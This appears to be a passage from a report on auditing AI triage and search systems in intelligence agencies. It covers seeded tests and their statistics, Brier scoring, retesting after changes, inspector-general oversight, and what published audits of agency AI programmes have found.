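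A surprise is a better starting point for an audit. If missiles turn up at another port, the auditor can search the agency's raw files for earlier messages about that port and trace each one forward through the workflow. Hindsight makes such messages look clearer than they did at the time. To reduce this effect, the auditor can mix them with similar messages that proved unimportant and ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to rank them all.

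### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all items that a system handles correctly, is almost useless for judging how well the system finds rare items. If 20 of 1,000,000 items matter, a system that never flags anything misses all 20 but is right about the other 999,980, so it is 99.998 per cent accurate. The table compares this system with the strict and loose detector thresholds from the earlier example.

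| | Never flags anything | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important items found | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | About 100 | About 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.998% | 99.989% | 99.5% |

Accuracy is a poor measure because the most accurate system finds none of the important items and the least accurate finds nearly all of them. An auditor should instead ask what share of important items the system misses and what share of its flags are worth reading. Reviewers' decisions give a fair estimate of the share worth reading. The share missed is much harder to estimate from real data, because nobody knows how many important items went unnoticed.

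### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor places items with known answers among real ones and counts how many the system or its users handle correctly. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then displays a message to the screener that the weapon was a test.

A perfect result in a small test proves less than it seems to. Suppose the auditor places 60 items and the system misses none. A system with a miss rate of 5 per cent would do this well with a probability of 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. The auditor can therefore only just rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For a test of n items with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate, p, comes from

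(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The answer is close to 3 / n when n is large. One miss raises the limit considerably.

| Items in the test | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 items with no misses. This assumes the items are independent and typical of the ones the agency cares about. Three hundred rewordings of the same message would be closer to a single test. If the 300 items are split equally among five kinds of problem, such as rare dialects and joined messages, there are only 60 of each, and the miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

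Seeded items may also be easier than real ones. Their writers can include only problems they have thought of, and they tend to write clear messages where the important fact is obvious. A real warning might be half a sentence in a bad recording. To make the test harder, the auditor can adapt items that the agency missed in the past and insert them as early in the workflow as possible. A recording in the dockworkers' dialect would test transcription, translation, triage and search, while an English text would test only the last two. Even so, it is safest to assume that the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

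Seeds can also change how reviewers behave. Three hundred seeds would outnumber the 20 important real items by 15 to 1. People find more targets when targets are common, as Wolfe's baggage experiment showed, so reviewers may do better during the test than on an ordinary day. Leaving seeds in permanently could preserve some of this benefit, but staff might start to assume that any strange message is a test. Telling them whether it was a test as soon as they respond, as airports do, makes this less likely.

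A fake message about missiles must never reach a commander as fact, so someone outside the analytic team should hold the list of seeds, and software should check every draft against it before approval. A test of the software alone can run on a separate copy of the system, as the removal test does.

### Scoring judgments against outcomes

Seeded tests show whether an item got through the workflow, but not whether analysts' probabilities were sound. To assess the probabilities, the agency can compare analysts' average Brier scores, where lower is better.

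Suppose three analysts estimate the chance that missiles will reach each of 100 ports this year, and missiles reach two of them. The first analyst says 0 per cent for every port and scores 0.02. The second says 2 per cent for every port and scores 0.0196. The third says 30 per cent for five ports, including the two that missiles reach, and 0 per cent for the rest, and scores 0.0125.

Only the third analyst's estimates would have helped anyone decide where to look, yet the three scores are very close. The scores also depend heavily on a single event. If one of the two shipments had gone to a port outside the third analyst's five, that analyst would have scored 0.0185, hardly better than the others. With two shipments a year, the agency would need many years of outcomes to tell skill from luck. It can learn faster from common questions, such as whether a ship will arrive on schedule, but an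 analyst who is good at those may not be good at recognising rare threats.

Many outcomes also remain unknown. An agency is more likely to check a warehouse if it believes the report about it, so it seldom learns whether the reports it dismissed were true. Following up a small random share of dismissed reports would help. A successful warning can also make a good forecast look wrong. If the navy stops the ship because of the warning, the missiles never arrive, so the agency should record any action that may have changed the outcome.

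According to The Cipher Brief, a structured record should show over time how reliable each source is. This could be the most practical use of outcome scoring, because a source that reports weekly produces far more results to score than an event that happens twice a year.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that the agency tested. A new model, a reworded prompt or a new data source can change which items get through. Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating prompts, search indexes and safety policies as versioned assets, with a record of who changed them and when. They also want the audit trail to include each test's scope and known limitations. A later reviewer could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the system on the dockworkers' dialect before a manager approved it.

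The simplest retest is to run the old and new versions on the same seeded items. The auditor should run each item several times and compare the results item by item, because a version with a higher total can still miss items that the old one found. Suppose the old version finds 285 of 300 items and the new one finds 288. The new version may have found 12 items that the old one missed, but failed to find 9 that the old one found. If all nine are in the dockworkers' dialect, the agency has a serious new problem even though the total improved.

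In ICD 505, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires agencies to test for "unexpected performance shifts" but does not define them. Before each test, an agency should set its own limits, such as three newly missed items of any one kind, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

The agency also needs limits that define what counts as unusual in daily use. Suppose a triage system usually flags about 5,000 messages a week, and the number rarely varies by more than 300. A week with 6,500 flags is clearly unusual, and either the system or the world may have changed. The agency can check by rerunning its fixed set of test items. If the results are the same, it is more likely that the incoming messages have changed, perhaps because something is happening at the port. If the results differ, the agency should look for a change in the software.

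Developers can gradually fit a system to test items they have seen, so the auditor should keep some items hidden and replace them regularly. A fixed core of older items is still useful for comparing results from different years.

Agencies also depend on one another's AI systems. ICD 505 requires an agency to give the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could significantly harm another agency's operations. This notice could matter to the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The office's only AI tool in 2024, which sorted and summarised foreign open-source reporting about drugs, came from another agency, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

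FBI officials told the same auditors that commercial products may contain AI that the supplier has not disclosed, and that suppliers do not have to obtain independent tests of the AI's accuracy. An agency cannot schedule a retest for a component it does not know about, but running the same seeded items every month could reveal that something has changed.

### Who audits and what they can see

Each agency audits its own analysis first. ICD 203 requires agencies to evaluate a selection of their finished products, but sets no minimum number or percentage. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined three military intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. The centres continued their reviews during the pandemic at a reduced level. Cyber Command, which was not formally required to conduct them, held none from March 2020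 to March 2023.

Inspectors general are more independent. Twelve of them oversee the 18 American intelligence agencies, and one has authority across the community. By law, this inspector general has "direct access" to all the information the office needs, however secret. But the *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes substantive delays and a lack of technical access to most records outside ODNI. The office must often get records through units that may be close to, or even led by, the people under examination.

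A forward trace is especially vulnerable if the agency chooses which source items the auditor sees, because the agency can leave out the ones it mishandled and the auditor may have no way to notice. Auditors therefore need to draw their own samples from the collection records. They also need time, and in March 2025 the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community disclosed that the office had delayed or deferred all of its discretionary work.

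Congressional committees can demand audits and change the law in response. A law passed in December 2022 required inspectors general to audit their agencies' AI efforts within two years. The intelligence community's inspector general says the office's work on AI at ODNI led to several provisions in the intelligence authorisation act for 2026.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner can call on a small panel of technical experts. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* notes that the panel's chair, Muffy Calder, is a computer scientist whose research includes AI. The panel could help inspectors understand a search system. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC, 2025) has criticised the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit, while welcoming the first signs of action.

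### What published audits have found

When Congress ordered audits of agencies' AI, it asked inspectors general to identify barriers to faster adoption, as well as to check whether agencies followed guidance on matters such as documentation and accuracy.

The Justice Department's audit is the most informative of those made public. Its auditors interviewed officials, read policies and checked whether the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office complied with 15 legal provisions. Ten had to wait for action by ODNI. Of the other five, the FBI had met three and the DEA office four. Both were more than a year late with a required report to Congress on their use of AI. The auditors also encouraged the DEA office to look for more uses of AI, because its staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports a month and produced about 800 intelligence products without automation. The auditors' description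 of their methods includes no test of whether AI outputs were correct.

Other audits are less informative for outsiders. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community found some barriers to adoption at ODNI but made no recommendations. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded in *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) that the department had more to do. Auditors at the Defense Intelligence Agency made ten recommendations, but the public summary, *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (DIA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), contains neither the recommendations nor the findings.

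The most relevant evaluation may be the one inspectors general completed in February 2026 of Maven, the NGA's image recognition programme. An unclassified summary by the NGA Office of Inspector General reports significant progress in bringing Maven into use, but no formal process for prioritising its current and future AI capabilities. The full report is classified, as is the single recommendation listed in the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*.

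The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) also announced an evaluation of AI in signals intelligence, but the inspectors do not appear to have published the results. In *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the DoW Office of Inspector General began checking whether the Pentagon has acted on earlier advice, including the advice on Maven and the advice from a classified 2023 evaluation of language technology.

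None of these public documents contains a miss rate, a false alarm rate or the results of a forward trace, although the classified reports may. As far as the public can tell, inspectors have examined policies and adoption much more than whether AI loses important items. If the Pentagon publishes the findings of the Minab inquiry, they could fill part of this gap. The public descriptions of the projects that the community's inspector general had under way at the end of March 2026 don't mention AI, but the subject of one inspection is secret.

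### Whether audits reward paperwork

One objection to audits is that they reward analysts for good records rather than good judgment. Checking that a product has a paragraph on alternative explanations is much easier than judging whether the alternatives were serious. Analysts might then add an alternative that nobody believes, or avoid an unusual conclusion because it is harder to document.

Congress requires agencies to report how compliance with ICD 203 affects analysts' evaluations, bonuses and promotions, which gives analysts an incentive to comply. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals and found strong support for all the directive's standards, but more for those that describe the aims of analysis than for those that describe the means. Respondents also believed that their organisations complied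 well, but this is weak evidence of actual compliance, which is itself only weak evidence of good judgment.

Records are still necessary because outcomes alone can mislead. An analyst who estimated a 30 per cent chance that missiles would arrive was not necessarily wrong if they did, and another who was right may have relied on a mistranslation. Reviewers can tell whether the reasoning was sound only if they have a record of it.

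The objection is strongest against audits that mainly count policies and completed requirements, as much of the Justice Department's audit did. It is weaker against forward traces and seeded tests, which can show that a message never reached an analyst even when the paperwork is good. To test judgment more directly, an auditor could give the same source items to a second analyst who has not seen the finished product. If the two analysts reach very different conclusions, the original judgment needs a closer look, even if its endnotes are perfect.
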